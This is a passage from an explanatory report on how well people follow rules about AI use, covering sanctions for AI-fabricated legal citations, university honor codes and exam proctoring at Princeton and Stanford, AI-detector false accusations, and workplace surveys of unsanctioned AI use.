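Lawyers accounted for 37% of the entries added between the first two counts and 41% of those added between the last two. Some of the harshest penalties date from this period, so the figures are evidence against a strong deterrent effect. But they are far from conclusive, because lawyers may have expanded their use of AI faster than other people, and judges may have become more likely to write about lawyers' errors. Judges can also fine people without lawyers for fake citations or dismiss their cases. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported that at least 24 of these litigants had been fined, and that the largest penalty was more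 than $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that many of them had also filed abusive lawsuits.

More litigants now represent themselves, too. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share from plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. The timing fits, but the study can't establish that AI caused the increase. The average number of filings by these plaintiffs rose by 55%. That explains only a small part of the growth in fake citations, because database entries for self-represented litigants more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026.

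Federal plaintiffs with lawyers file almost five times as many civil cases as those without. If the database's 60–40 split holds in federal court, self-represented litigants are about seven times as likely per case to appear in it. Part of this gap is probably due to the difficulty they have checking citations. Liu and colleagues note that many don't know AI can invent cases and lack access to commercial legal databases, which can charge up to $100 per search. Free US collections are incomplete, but Canada has a free public database that covers courts throughout the country, and one tribunal there described the check as "a simple search".

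Raising fines would do little to make these litigants more careful, because many of them can't easily check what a chatbot tells them. Liu and colleagues warn that such litigants may instead give up AI altogether, even though they stand to gain the most from cheap legal help. In Cohen-Sasson's sample of complaints written without a court form, however, those with signs of AI drafting were dismissed more often than the others (61.1% against 53.6%), and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. This doesn't show that AI hurt their chances, since it may have helped people file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped.

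### What a large firm's checks can prevent

Most lawyers caught submitting fabricated citations work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and identified 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. A solo lawyer has no colleague to read a brief before filing and may not be able to afford the best research tools. But the paper doesn't compare these figures with the share of all filings that come from small firms, so they don't establish that lawyers there make more errors per brief.

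*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, wrote to a federal bankruptcy judge to apologize for a filing full of AI errors, including invented citations. Whatever internal rules and reviews the firm had, they did not keep the errors out of court. One failure doesn't show that such safeguards are useless, since the errors they catch never become public. Only two of Pfefferkorn's 129 firms had more than 1,000 lawyers, perhaps partly because large firms check their filings more thoroughly.

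Limiting staff to approved tools doesn't by itself prevent fabricated citations. In 2025, lawyers at Morgan & Morgan, a large personal injury firm, filed motions in Wyoming that cited eight nonexistent cases generated by the firm's in-house AI platform. The court removed the lawyer who drafted the motions from the case and imposed a $3,000 fine. It fined two others $1,000 each for signing the motions without reading them. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let one of the signers, T. Michael Morgan, appear in another case, partly because of the Wyoming sanction.

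An internal policy probably helps most if it requires a second person to open every cited case before filing. A policy that only tells lawyers to verify AI output relies on the same busy people who were tempted to skip the check. In *Farris*, the court said the lawyer fell short of his obligations by leaving "staff" to supervise the output of a legal research tool.

### When judges use AI

The October 2025 database also attributed AI-invented material to two US judges. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, so a judge who signs an order citing a fake case cannot be fined under it. The parties can ask the judge to correct the order, or they can appeal.

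Judges' use of AI is governed mostly by their own courts' policies. Demir reports that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address invented output. The Illinois Supreme Court allows AI in court proceedings, subject to ethical safeguards and oversight. In Canada, Chief Justice Crampton has cautioned against using AI to decide cases for now but has not ruled it out after public consultation, according to Khanna's *AI, AI, Captain! Federal Court Mandates Disclosure of AI-Usage in Court Filings*. There is too little public information about judges' AI use to tell whether these policies affect it.

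A judge's mistake can do more harm than a lawyer's because other courts may rely on the decision. Even a careful judge can spread fake case law by accident. Judge Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to his ruling in *Mata* as an example, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research services, loaded the opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days.

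### A uniform rule or the existing duty

Supporters of a uniform rule object that a lawyer's obligations now depend on which judge gets the case. The federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require disclosure and verification throughout their districts. The Illinois Supreme Court says judges should not require lawyers to disclose AI use, but its guidance isn't binding and several judges in the state require disclosure anyway, according to National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026).

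Penalties are inconsistent as well. Out-of-state lawyers often work with a local lawyer who knows the court. In June 2026, a Mississippi judge disqualified two local lawyers and fined them $1,000 each because they hadn't reviewed the filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge spared a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, while two colleagues were fined $3,000.

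Rodriguez is more concerned that courts interpret Rule 11 itself differently. Judges usually raise the issue of fake citations themselves. In those cases, most federal appeals courts ask whether the lawyer acted reasonably, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen*, a lawyer cited three fake cases that his client had given him, believing another lawyer had found them. The judge saw "extreme carelessness" but no bad faith, and imposed no sanction. Rodriguez would apply the reasonableness test everywhere, make it easier for opponents to recover their costs, and abolish the 21-day safe harbor for fake cases.

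The first two changes would make the existing duty easier to enforce. Abolishing the safe harbor is riskier. It would encourage opponents to alert the judge sooner, but a lawyer who discovered a fake citation would have less reason to withdraw it quickly. Several courts have tried to encourage that candor.

Opponents of new rules think Rule 11 already covers the problem. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases has already made a false certification and may be just as willing to make another. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* adds that some judges' orders are vague or cover AI tools that don't invent anything. Such orders can also intrude on lawyers' confidential preparation and discourage the use of tools that might make legal help cheaper. Westlaw and Lexis have used AI to rank search results for decades, so an order to disclose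 "any use of AI" could technically apply to almost every brief.

This is a good argument against broad disclosure orders, and the Canadian experience supports it. The argument is weaker against requiring a short statement that every cited case exists and is accurately cited. In the experiment with 21 honesty oaths, promises that named the specific act tended to work better than appeals to honor, and Florida's new rule is also specific. Such a statement might prompt a rushed lawyer to check the citations, even though it adds nothing to the legal duty. It can't do much to stop lawyers who are willing to lie, and fewer lawyers now need to be told about the risk. By February 2026 the Fifth Circuit thought that lawyers had no excuse for ignorance after so many news stories, training courses and judges' warnings.

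A check built into the filing process would depend less on the lawyer's conscience. The National Law Review article on disclosure rules proposes that lawyers submit a copy of every case they cite, so that the court's filing system can reject any brief with a case missing. The article argues that an invented case could never pass because it has no text to submit, but the lawyers in *Mata* submitted text that ChatGPT had written for invented cases. Another proposal in the same publication would avoid this problem by requiring links to authoritative legal sources.

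Either system would miss many of the newer errors. The Fifth Circuit has observed that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases or false claims about them, and Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database involve a real authority that doesn't support the lawyer's point. Lawyers may have learned to check that a case exists without reading it, which would mean the sanctions have partly worked. The shift could also come from AI tools that draw on real legal databases and so tend to misstate real cases rather than invent new ones. In *Farris*, for example, a Westlaw tool produced three fake quotations but no fake cases.

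Software can look for these errors, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old briefs and had AI agents search for them. An agent based on GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were planted errors. For an agent based on the newer Opus 4.8, about 76% of the flags were correct, but it found only 63% of the errors. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error. Errors should be rarer in ordinary filings, so a court that ran these agents on them would probably get a larger share of false alarms. Some false alarms in the test arose because a real case was missing from the free database that the agents searched. A filing system could request a copy of the case or a link to it from the lawyer before rejecting the brief, which would resolve many of these alarms before they reached a judge.

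## Universities: honor codes, AI declarations and supervised exams

Teachers who doubt an essay usually can't establish who wrote it, whereas a judge can look up a citation. Universities therefore have to trust students, count on classmates to report cheating, or watch students work. For more than a century, some American colleges have had honor codes that rely mainly on trust and peer reporting. Researchers compared these colleges with others long before chatbots existed.

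### Cheating at colleges with and without codes

In 1964 William Bowers published a survey of almost 6,000 students on 99 campuses. Students at colleges with honor codes reported less cheating. *Academic dishonesty* (McCabe and Treviño, 1993) found the same among 6,096 students at 31 colleges. Donald McCabe's surveys of 1990, 1995 and 1999 together covered more than 12,000 students on 48 campuses. In those surveys, serious cheating on tests was typically a third to a half less common on campuses with a code, and serious cheating on written work was a quarter to a third less common.

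In the large experiment on honesty oaths, the share of players who cheated fell by only about a fifth. But a traditional honor code involves much more than signing a promise. Students often take exams without supervision, sit on the committee that judges their classmates, and have a duty to report cheating.

Of the influences McCabe and Treviño measured, students' beliefs about how much their peers cheated best predicted their own cheating. This fits Bicchieri's definition of a norm, in which people follow a norm only while they believe that enough others do. The beliefs students reported could also be an excuse, because students who cheat have a reason to say that everybody does.

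The surveys can't establish that codes make students honest. Colleges choose whether to have a code, and applicants who dislike codes can go elsewhere. McCabe and Treviño also began recruiting with 33 institutions that had attended a 1988 conference on honor systems, so the 14 colleges with codes that agreed to take part probably took their codes seriously. And students who have signed a pledge may be more reluctant to admit breaking it, even in an anonymous survey.

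Codes also change what professors do. *Faculty and academic integrity* found that professors at colleges with codes were more willing to leave monitoring and discipline to the system, while professors at other colleges were more likely to try to catch cheats themselves. If students at a college with a code stop reporting each other, there may be nobody else checking for cheating.

### Princeton's unsupervised exams

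Princeton had one of the strongest norms of this kind. Under its Honor Code of 1893, students write a pledge on every in-class exam and must report suspected violations to a student-run Honor Committee. Jarrett and Gordin explain in *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (2026) that the faculty saw the duty to report as a substitute for supervision and therefore banned proctors in its own rules. The code covers only in-class exams, while a committee of faculty and students handles cheating on essays, problem sets and take-home exams.

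Students' commitment to reporting cheating was already shaky in 1996, when the student newspaper polled 2,002 of them. Only 2% admitted to cheating, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Commitment to Honor Code Tenets Shaky* (1996), but 60% said they wouldn't report a close friend they saw cheat on an in-class exam. About 62% said they would report someone they didn't know well.

The newspaper, The Daily Princetonian, has surveyed graduating seniors every year since 2022.

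| Graduating class | Said they had cheated | Knew of a violation and kept silent | Reported a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36% | | |
| 2024 | 28.8% | 42% | Nobody |
| 2025 | 30% | 44.6% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 24.8% | 46.8% | Under 1% |

These rates aren't comparable with the 2% from 1996, because the newer surveys cover assignments as well as exams. The rate was highest in the class that graduated before ChatGPT's release, so the surveys don't suggest that chatbots caused a large increase in cheating. That class's rate may have been higher because it spent part of its degree studying remotely. The Daily Princetonian's *Senior Survey 2025* (2025) describes the Class of 2025 as the last to have had a pandemic year, which might help explain why the rate fell in 2026. Princeton's rates weren't unusually high. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Harvard student newspaper in which 47% of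 850 seniors said they had cheated.

Reporting, however, had almost disappeared. Of the 501 respondents to the 2025 survey, about 223 knew of a violation and did not report it, while two reported one. Princeton's rule depended on students watching each other, but by this measure they had almost stopped reporting what they saw.

Admitted cheating fell between 2025 and 2026, but forbidden AI use rose. *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* (Cipriano, 2025) reports that 25% of arts and sciences seniors and 37% of engineering seniors in the Class of 2025 had used an LLM on an assignment that didn't allow it. The Daily Princetonian (2026) reports rates of 27% and 46% for the Class of 2026. If the mix of degrees stayed about the same, roughly 32% of the Class of 2026 had used AI when it was forbidden. Only 24.8% said they had cheated, so at least 7% of the class seem to have broken an AI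 ban without considering it cheating.

Some Stanford students take a similar view. In focus groups and surveys, they described chatbots as a "24-7 TA" (teaching assistant), and many thought AI was a helpful tool as long as the final work represented their own understanding. A norm against cheating can therefore stay strong while students stop applying it to AI. A pledge not to cheat would do little to change this, because these students could sign it sincerely.

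### The vote for supervision

In April 2026 Michael Gordin, Princeton's dean of the college, proposed supervising in-class exams. Students and professors had increasingly asked for this because they thought cheating had become widespread. AI had made it easier to cheat on an exam, and small devices made cheating harder for classmates to notice. Professors had also replaved many take-home exams with in-class ones, partly because of AI, which increased the tension over conduct in the exam room.

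Gordin's other reason was social media. Students reportedly feared that their peers would shame or expose them online if they reported someone, so many reported anonymously, and the university struggled to investigate those reports. Close-knit groups can enforce norms through gossip and reputation, as Ellickson's whalers did, but a group that dislikes informers more than cheaters will use the same means to punish informers, which protects the cheaters.

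The proposal reports that a majority of students favored proctoring or were indifferent, which makes them sound more united than they were. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that in the student government's poll of 806 students, 50.1% were in favor and 44.9% opposed. The faculty approved the change on May 11 with one vote against.

Since July 1, 2026, Princeton instructors have had to supervise all in-class exams. The change required rewriting only one line of the faculty's rules. Instructors watch without interfering, report suspected violations to the Honor Committee and testify if needed. Students still write the honor code's pledge, still have a duty to report, and still judge the cases.

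Gordin acknowledged that supervision wouldn't eliminate cheating, but students and professors expected it to deter a good deal of it. Nagin's research on police as sentinels gives this some support. A proctor may also protect innocent students, because the Honor Committee gets a witness who has no friends among the students and no reason to stay anonymous.

Proctors probably deter less cheating when each one has to watch more students. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who runs the academic integrity office at the University of California, San Diego, calls proctoring a "medium-security" measure in an Inside Higher Ed article republished by AACRAO, an association of university registrars. A proctor can check identities and look for phones and smart glasses with 30 students, but this is very difficult with 600 students and ten minutes between classes.

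### Stanford and the first supervised term

Stanford's students wrote its Honor Code in 1921, and for a century it kept instructors from supervising exams. Peer reporting had already failed there before ChatGPT. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026), students reported two of the 136 violations recorded in 2018–19 and none of the 393 recorded in 2020–21, during the pandemic. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who co-chairs the university's working group on academic integrity, says upset students had often told her about cheating they had seen. She says that in large classes they might not know the cheater's name, or they didn't want to be a witness.

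Stanford's Academic Integrity Working Group began a pilot of supervised exams with seven courses in spring 2024. By autumn 2025, courses in the pilot had more than 7,500 enrollments, according to the group's *Fall Recommendations* (2025). Instructors reported that supervision clarified standards and reduced students' frustration, and one student said it felt like "more of a fair level playing field". Stanford's published findings mostly concern opinions and logistics and include no estimate of how much cheating fell. Because instructors volunteered for the pilot, a simple comparison with other courses could have been misleading anyway.

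Poehlmann told Stanford University's Faculty Senate that the old system put an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to either cheat to keep up or report their peers. The senate then voted unanimously to allow proctoring, according to the university's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026). Since September 1, 2026, instructors may supervise any in-person exam, but the university's *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring* states that they don't have to.

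The last of the governing bodies approved detailed rules at the end of November, in time for the autumn finals. *GSC votes to allocate up to $40,000 for Blackfest 2027* (Dunne, 2026) reports that the new bylaw tells students to expect supervision at most in-person exams. The bylaw also says the Honor Code doesn't require students to report violations, though it encourages them to share concerns. Stanford has kept the promise of honesty but dropped compulsory peer reporting, whereas Princeton has kept both.

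Neither university has published results from the first term. In late September, The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) reported a rise in AI-related cases, but its figures predate supervision. The new figures could easily mislead, because proctors will see cheating that classmates missed or did not report, so cases could rise even if fewer students cheat.

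Exam scores might be a better measure. An alumnus who commented on Bonette's article welcomed proctors and predicted that grades would drop. A drop in scores on similar exams taken by similar students would suggest that some earlier scores had come from cheating. Stanford could compare proctored and unproctored sections of the same course, but its bylaw recommends that all sections follow the same practice. That is fairer to students, though it removes the most useful comparison group.

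### Declarations and course policies

Supervision covers only exams. For essays and homework, many universities ask students to declare any AI use, but early evidence suggests that many students don't. Chahna Gonsalves (2024) studied King's Business School in London, where coursework cover sheets included a compulsory AI declaration, and found that up to 74% of students failed to declare their use. They feared the consequences, found the guidance unclear, saw the rule enforced inconsistently and followed other students' example.

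That leaves roughly one student in four who declared AI use, about the same as the rough estimate for authors at BMJ's journals. Both groups had to answer a direct question, and most of those who had used AI apparently still didn't say so. Students may have even more reason than authors to keep quiet, because the person who reads the declaration also grades the work.

Princeton has required students to disclose permitted AI use since 2024, but there seem to be no figures on how many do. The rule also bars students from submitting AI output as their own work and lets each instructor set a course policy. In the senior thesis *When ChatGPT Co-Authors*, Monesmith (2026) reviewed 461 Princeton syllabi and found that nearly 60% didn't mention generative AI.

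Students interpret this silence in different ways. Nadia Makuc, who chaired the Honor Committee, told Cipriano that many students used AI simply because their professors hadn't made the rules clear. Meredith Martin, an English professor, heard from students who feared breaking the Honor Code by accident. Some of ICML's area chairs were similarly cautious when they had no specific guidance.

At Stanford, policies can also differ between sections of the same course. The university's working group found that students considered this confusing or unfair, and were frustrated when one instructor banned a use that another recommended without explaining why. The mathematics department has since introduced a common policy across its courses. *COLLEGE and PWR implement new policies* (Weiner, 2026) covers new AI policies in two Stanford programs.

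Clearer policies might help students who want to comply, but they don't necessarily reduce AI use. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,041 UK undergraduates for a report published in February 2025. Of these, 80% said their university's AI policy was clear, and 76% thought their university would spot AI use in assessed work. Yet 88% had used AI for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier, and 18% had put AI-generated text directly into their work. Much of the other use, such as having a chatbot explain a concept, was probably allowed.

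The 2026 Princeton survey comes closest to comparing course policies, because it asked the same students what they did when AI was allowed and when it was banned.

| Used ChatGPT or another LLM | When allowed | When banned |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and sciences seniors | Over 80% | 27% |
| Engineering seniors | Over 90% | 46% |

Bans seem to have kept about half of the engineers and two-thirds of the others from using AI. The real effect could be greater, since a student who broke a ban once in four years counts the same as one who did so every week. It could also be smaller, because people underreport what they aren't supposed to do, and because instructors may allow AI mostly for the tasks where it is most useful. In the ICML survey, far fewer reviewers also reported using an LLM under the ban than under the permissive policy.

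A large course with many sections could easily run a much better test by assigning one of two AI policies to each section by lottery, then giving all students the same supervised exam and an anonymous survey. This would show whether the stricter policy changed how students used AI or what they learned. Stanford's sections already had different policies, but nobody assigned them at random.

### Misconduct cases

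About 140 of the 501 seniors in the 2025 survey said they had used ChatGPT on an assignment that prohibited it. Princeton recorded 10 infractions involving AI on take-home work in 2023–24, among students of all years. Its Honor Committee found only 14 students responsible for using unauthorized material during in-person exams between 2020 and 2025, twice as many as in the previous five years. A student who used AI against the rules had little reason to expect a penalty.

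The numbers are low partly because professors don't like reporting students. Those who spoke to Cipriano said evidence was hard to find and an accusation could have serious consequences. "I'm not interested in being a police officer", said Daniel Notterman, who teaches molecular biology. Kansas State University (2026) notes that its count excludes violations that faculty handle without a formal report.

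Misconduct cases have risen at several universities, but they have also risen and fallen for reasons other than AI:

- Williams College recorded 25 honor code violations in each of the two academic years before 2025–26, then 55 in autumn 2025 alone. The Williams Record attributes the increase mainly to prohibited AI use, but the committee that hears the cases had also changed.
- Kansas State processed 273 reports in 2025–26, up from 179 a year earlier. The university had received far more, 427, in 2020–21, before ChatGPT.
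- Ohio State's reported cases rose by 57% between 2014 and 2018, according to Fortune.

The University of Virginia offers a rough test of milder penalties. For most of its history, its student-run honor system could punish students only by expelling them. In 2023, students changed the rules to allow other penalties, such as a two-semester leave or making amends, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. Reports to the honor system have increased in every committee term since the new rules took effect that July, reaching 101 in 2025–26 (The Cavalier Daily, 2026).

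Students and professors may be more willing to report someone when that person might not be expelled. If so, a harsh penalty can defeat its purpose by making punishment less likely. This would also fit Ostrom's finding that long-lasting commons start with mild sanctions. But Virginia changed its penalties eight months after ChatGPT's release, so students may have been cheating more.

A penalty can also be so mild that it suggests violations aren't serious. At Stanford, students who lose credit for a course because of a violation can retake it for full credit, and the new transcript entry doesn't show what happened. Only two other universities have such a policy. Larry Marshall, who runs Stanford's discipline office, told the Faculty Senate that the problem will persist if the university signals that AI violations aren't a "big deal" (Schmidt, 2026, *Faculty Senate reviews AI disciplinary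 policy*). He asked the senate to study the policy but didn't propose a change.

### Accusations based on detectors

Some universities have used AI detectors to try to catch more students misusing AI, which has led to false accusations. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, ABC News reported in October 2025. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and some students waited months to be cleared. A deputy vice-chancellor told ABC News that the figures were substantially overstated. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

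Vanderbilt University had switched off the same detector in August 2023. Turnitin claimed that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written papers. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so it calculated that about 750 could have been wrongly labeled. This estimate assumes students wrote nearly all of the papers themselves, which was probably true of most papers that year. Detectors have improved since then, but they can still flag an essay that a student wrote and then polished with a chatbot, which some courses allow.

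A false accusation can harm a student even if they are eventually cleared. Bob Ottilie, a lawyer who founded the Student Justice Project, argues that Stanford's discipline office presumes guilt and that this pushes students to plead guilty. Ottilie campaigns on the issue, and his letter to the student newspaper isn't evidence of how often innocent students confess. If any do, the number of students found responsible includes some who did nothing wrong.

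Of the 98 formal cases that William & Mary had resolved by July 2026, 18 ended without a charge or with a finding that the student wasn't responsible (William & Mary, 2026). These students weren't necessarily innocent, since there may have been too little evidence. The other 80 cases led to 68 findings of using unauthorized materials, a category that could include notes and phones as well as chatbots.

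Fear of false accusation also changes honest students' behavior. At Randolph College in Virginia, which has an honor code, students can choose to take tests in a supervised room. Holly Tatum, a psychology professor there, says many like to do so because nobody can then accuse them of cheating, and she expects more to choose it because of AI. In theory, as more honest students prove their honesty this way, the others look more suspicious and feel more pressure to do the same. An honor code could then become a system of supervised exams without a formal decision to change it.

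### Telling students the rules or changing the task

*Talk is cheap*, by Corbin, Dawson and Liu, distinguishes "discursive" measures, which only communicate rules, from structural changes, which alter the assessment itself. Discursive measures include AI declarations, course policies, and "traffic light" labels that mark an assignment red, amber or green for AI use. Real traffic lights work partly because other drivers, cameras and police can see who ignores them, but nobody sees a student who ignores a red label at home.

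Suppose a history course bases its whole grade on an essay. A discursive response would ban AI in the syllabus and add an AI declaration to the cover sheet. A structural response would have students write part of the essay in class or discuss the finished essay with the instructor. A student could still have a chatbot write the draft, but would have to understand it well enough to answer questions.

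Most of the professors Cipriano interviewed had recently replaced take-home work with in-person assessments. Michael Brinley's course on Soviet history now has in-class quizzes, an oral midterm and an in-person final instead of essays. Stanford's working group recommends oral presentations, small tutorials and writing assignments split into several in-person stages. It also suggests giving homework less weight in the grade, which makes cheating on it less rewarding but no harder.

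The evidence that in-person work is more honest comes mostly from students' own accounts. Stanford students said unpermitted help was far more common on work done outside the classroom, even though most exams were still unsupervised. The setting itself therefore seems to deter some cheating, and supervising exams addresses the smaller part of the problem.

The two kinds of measures overlap somewhat. A supervised exam still needs a rule about phones and someone to enforce it. Stanford's Academic Integrity Working Group (2026) tells students to switch off their devices and put them in a bag, and to bring ordinary glasses if they wear prescription smart glasses. Explaining a rule may also matter more than Corbin and colleagues allow. If some students don't regard AI use as cheating, a clear explanation could change what they do without supervision, though it won't stop students who knowingly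 break the rule.

Structural changes also differ in how well they prevent cheating. Online exams are particularly easy to cheat on, even with software that locks the browser or tracks students' eyes, because students can look at a second computer or a television screen in the room. Stanford's working group strongly discourages remote proctoring.

### What supervision costs

Opponents at Princeton mainly worried about trust. James Wright, who graduated in 1958, remembered "a tiny surge of pride" each time he signed the pledge, and thought the change would diminish it. *Can honor survive the 21st century?* (2026), a guest essay in The Daily Princetonian, argues that the main issue is "what kind of community you are willing to live in", not how students take exams. In Oberlin College's student newspaper, a student criticized a similar change there. A proposal for college-wide proctoring at Middlebury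 College failed in December 2025. When Stanford first considered proctoring, students feared that it would make the campus more hostile and that proctors would watch Black and brown students more closely.

Losing trust could also have practical effects. In the day-care experiment, parents who had to pay a fine came late more often, perhaps because they no longer felt they owed the teachers a favor. Students who are watched during exams might likewise feel less bound by honor when they write essays at home. Faster growth after 2026 than before in the share of seniors who use AI against a ban, as measured by Princeton's senior survey, could be a sign of this. But trust was already low. Students who did their own work told Cipriano they felt they were falling behind classmates who used AI, and some of Princeton's students asked for supervision for that reason.

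The staff and space needed for proctoring are easier to estimate. In Stanford's example of a class of 200, about 30 students have disability accommodations, 22 are athletes who may be traveling, and 8 are off campus, so up to 60 may need a separate arrangement. Stanford opened a testing center for some students with accommodations, but in October 2025 it could seat only 72 people at a time. Poehlmann, who teaches very large courses and supports proctoring, called this "a huge ask on faculty".

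Supervised exams also can't test everything. They favor students who think quickly under pressure, and nobody can do weeks of research in an exam room. Brian Conrad, a mathematician on Stanford's working group, considers it "very unfortunate" that timed assessments probably have to count for much more of the grade than they used to, and homework for less. Notterman gave up a take-home midterm that his students had enjoyed. Students could also lose final projects done in their own time. One recent graduate of Haverford College, which has had an honor code since 1897, told WHYY that he "never really had exams" there and had benefited from such projects.

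Some Princeton alumni would rather redesign exams so that students gain less from cheating. Peter Turchi, a former professor of aerospace engineering, used to let students in large classes bring their books and notes, so that memorizing formulas gave no advantage. Another graduate suggested allowing internet access in some exams. An exam like this is harder to design now than a few years ago, because a current chatbot can answer most questions that a student could answer in three hours. It would have to test how well students use AI and judge its output, which is worth knowing but isn't the same as what they can do without it.

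A few assignments may be worth keeping even though nobody can police them. David Bell, a history professor at Princeton, dropped his take-home midterm because of cheating but kept the final research paper, which he considers too important to lose. For that paper he relies on persuasion and plans to "continue to preach against AI".

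## Other workplaces: what employees say about following AI policy

Outsiders rarely see the work done in an ordinary company or government office, so they can't run a detector over it or look up its citations. Most of the evidence therefore comes from asking employees whether they follow the rules. Researchers often call AI use outside an organization's approved systems "shadow AI", a term that *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) borrows from earlier work.

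### What AI users admitted

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey of this kind, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped fund it. They questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 32,000 were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Employees who used AI answered questions about misconduct that began "At your work, how often have you…" on a scale from "never" to "very often".

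| What AI users said they had done at work | At least rarely | At least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 48% | 34% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% | 38% |
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 61% | 42% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 55% | 39% |
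| Made mistakes because of AI | 56% | 31% |

About 32% of all employees in the study had broken an AI policy, including those who did so "rarely". This is because 44% of AI users had broken one, and 27% of employees never used AI at work. People often overstate the result by citing the study as showing that about half of employees break AI policy.

It is also unclear which policies they had in mind. Only about two in five employees said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know. Some of those who admitted a breach were probably thinking of other rules, such as those on confidentiality. Hiding AI use doesn't necessarily break a rule, because many employers don't ask staff to disclose it. Some employees may hide it because colleagues tend to trust people less when they disclose using AI.

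The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think people may have underreported their misuse. They ran the study independently of its sponsor, KPMG, but KPMG advises companies on AI, so it benefits if executives worry about how their staff use AI.

### Whether the figures have moved

The Melbourne figures date from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Later surveys used different questions, and many of their sponsors have something to sell. HR Dive reported one by Anagram, a security training company. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* covered another by the software company PagerDuty, and HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* described an online poll of 1,020 employees. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 25,000 people in the UK, according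 to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

| Survey | What people said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | Brought their own AI tools to work | 78% of AI users |
| Anagram, August 2025 | Used banned AI tools | 45% |
| Online poll, May 2026 | Used AI tools they had found themselves | 76% |
| PagerDuty, mid-2026 | Used AI tools they thought were not permitted | 66% |
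| Deloitte UK, September 2026 | Used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |

These figures can't show a trend, because bringing your own tool isn't a violation if the employer doesn't object, and the surveys covered very different people. Technology Decisions' *Majority of office workers use AI at work despite policies* (2026) explains that PagerDuty's survey included 250 Australians, all in non-technical jobs at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Deloitte's figure covers all workers, of whom 63% had used AI at work, so it corresponds to roughly 15% of AI users. That is still far below Melbourne's 44%, but Deloitte's figure wouldn't include employees who broke a policy in other ways, such as pasting customer data into an approved tool. Deloitte also advises companies on AI, so a commercial interest doesn't always produce an alarming number.

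Gallup has surveyed US employees about AI repeatedly since 2023. Makridis (2026) analyzed data on more than 30,000 of them in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*. The share who used AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. The share who strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy rose from 15% in 2024 to 26%. The data don't track whether employees break rules, so they can't show whether noncompliance has risen or fallen.

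Tracking software avoids the problem of dishonest answers. Cyberhaven, a data security firm that monitors hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees had used AI through personal accounts and that almost 40% of AI interactions involved sensitive data, Claims Journal reports. But Cyberhaven has a product to sell, and using a personal account doesn't prove a breach. Employers also often can't see what staff do with chatbots on their own phones.

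### Why bans look worse than no policy

Gillespie and colleagues asked AI users whether they had uploaded sensitive material to public tools or done something similar. Of those whose employer banned generative AI, 67% said they had, compared with 56% of those whose employer had a policy guiding AI use, 38% of those who weren't sure whether a policy existed, and 33% of those whose employer had none. The researchers conclude that bans may be ineffective and that employees need clear guidance and education.

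The comparison is weak evidence against bans because only AI users answered the question, which would have left out most employees who obeyed a ban. Suppose 73% of staff use AI at a company without a policy, and a ban would reduce this to 30%. At the reported rates, 24% of all staff would upload sensitive material without a policy and 20% would under the ban, so the ban would reduce uploads even though the remaining users would be much more likely to make them.

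Companies may also introduce bans because staff have already leaked something. Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*. The Melbourne study suggests that rules do keep some people from using AI. Of the employees who never used it at work, 14% (about 4% of all employees) said one reason was that AI tools weren't approved or allowed.

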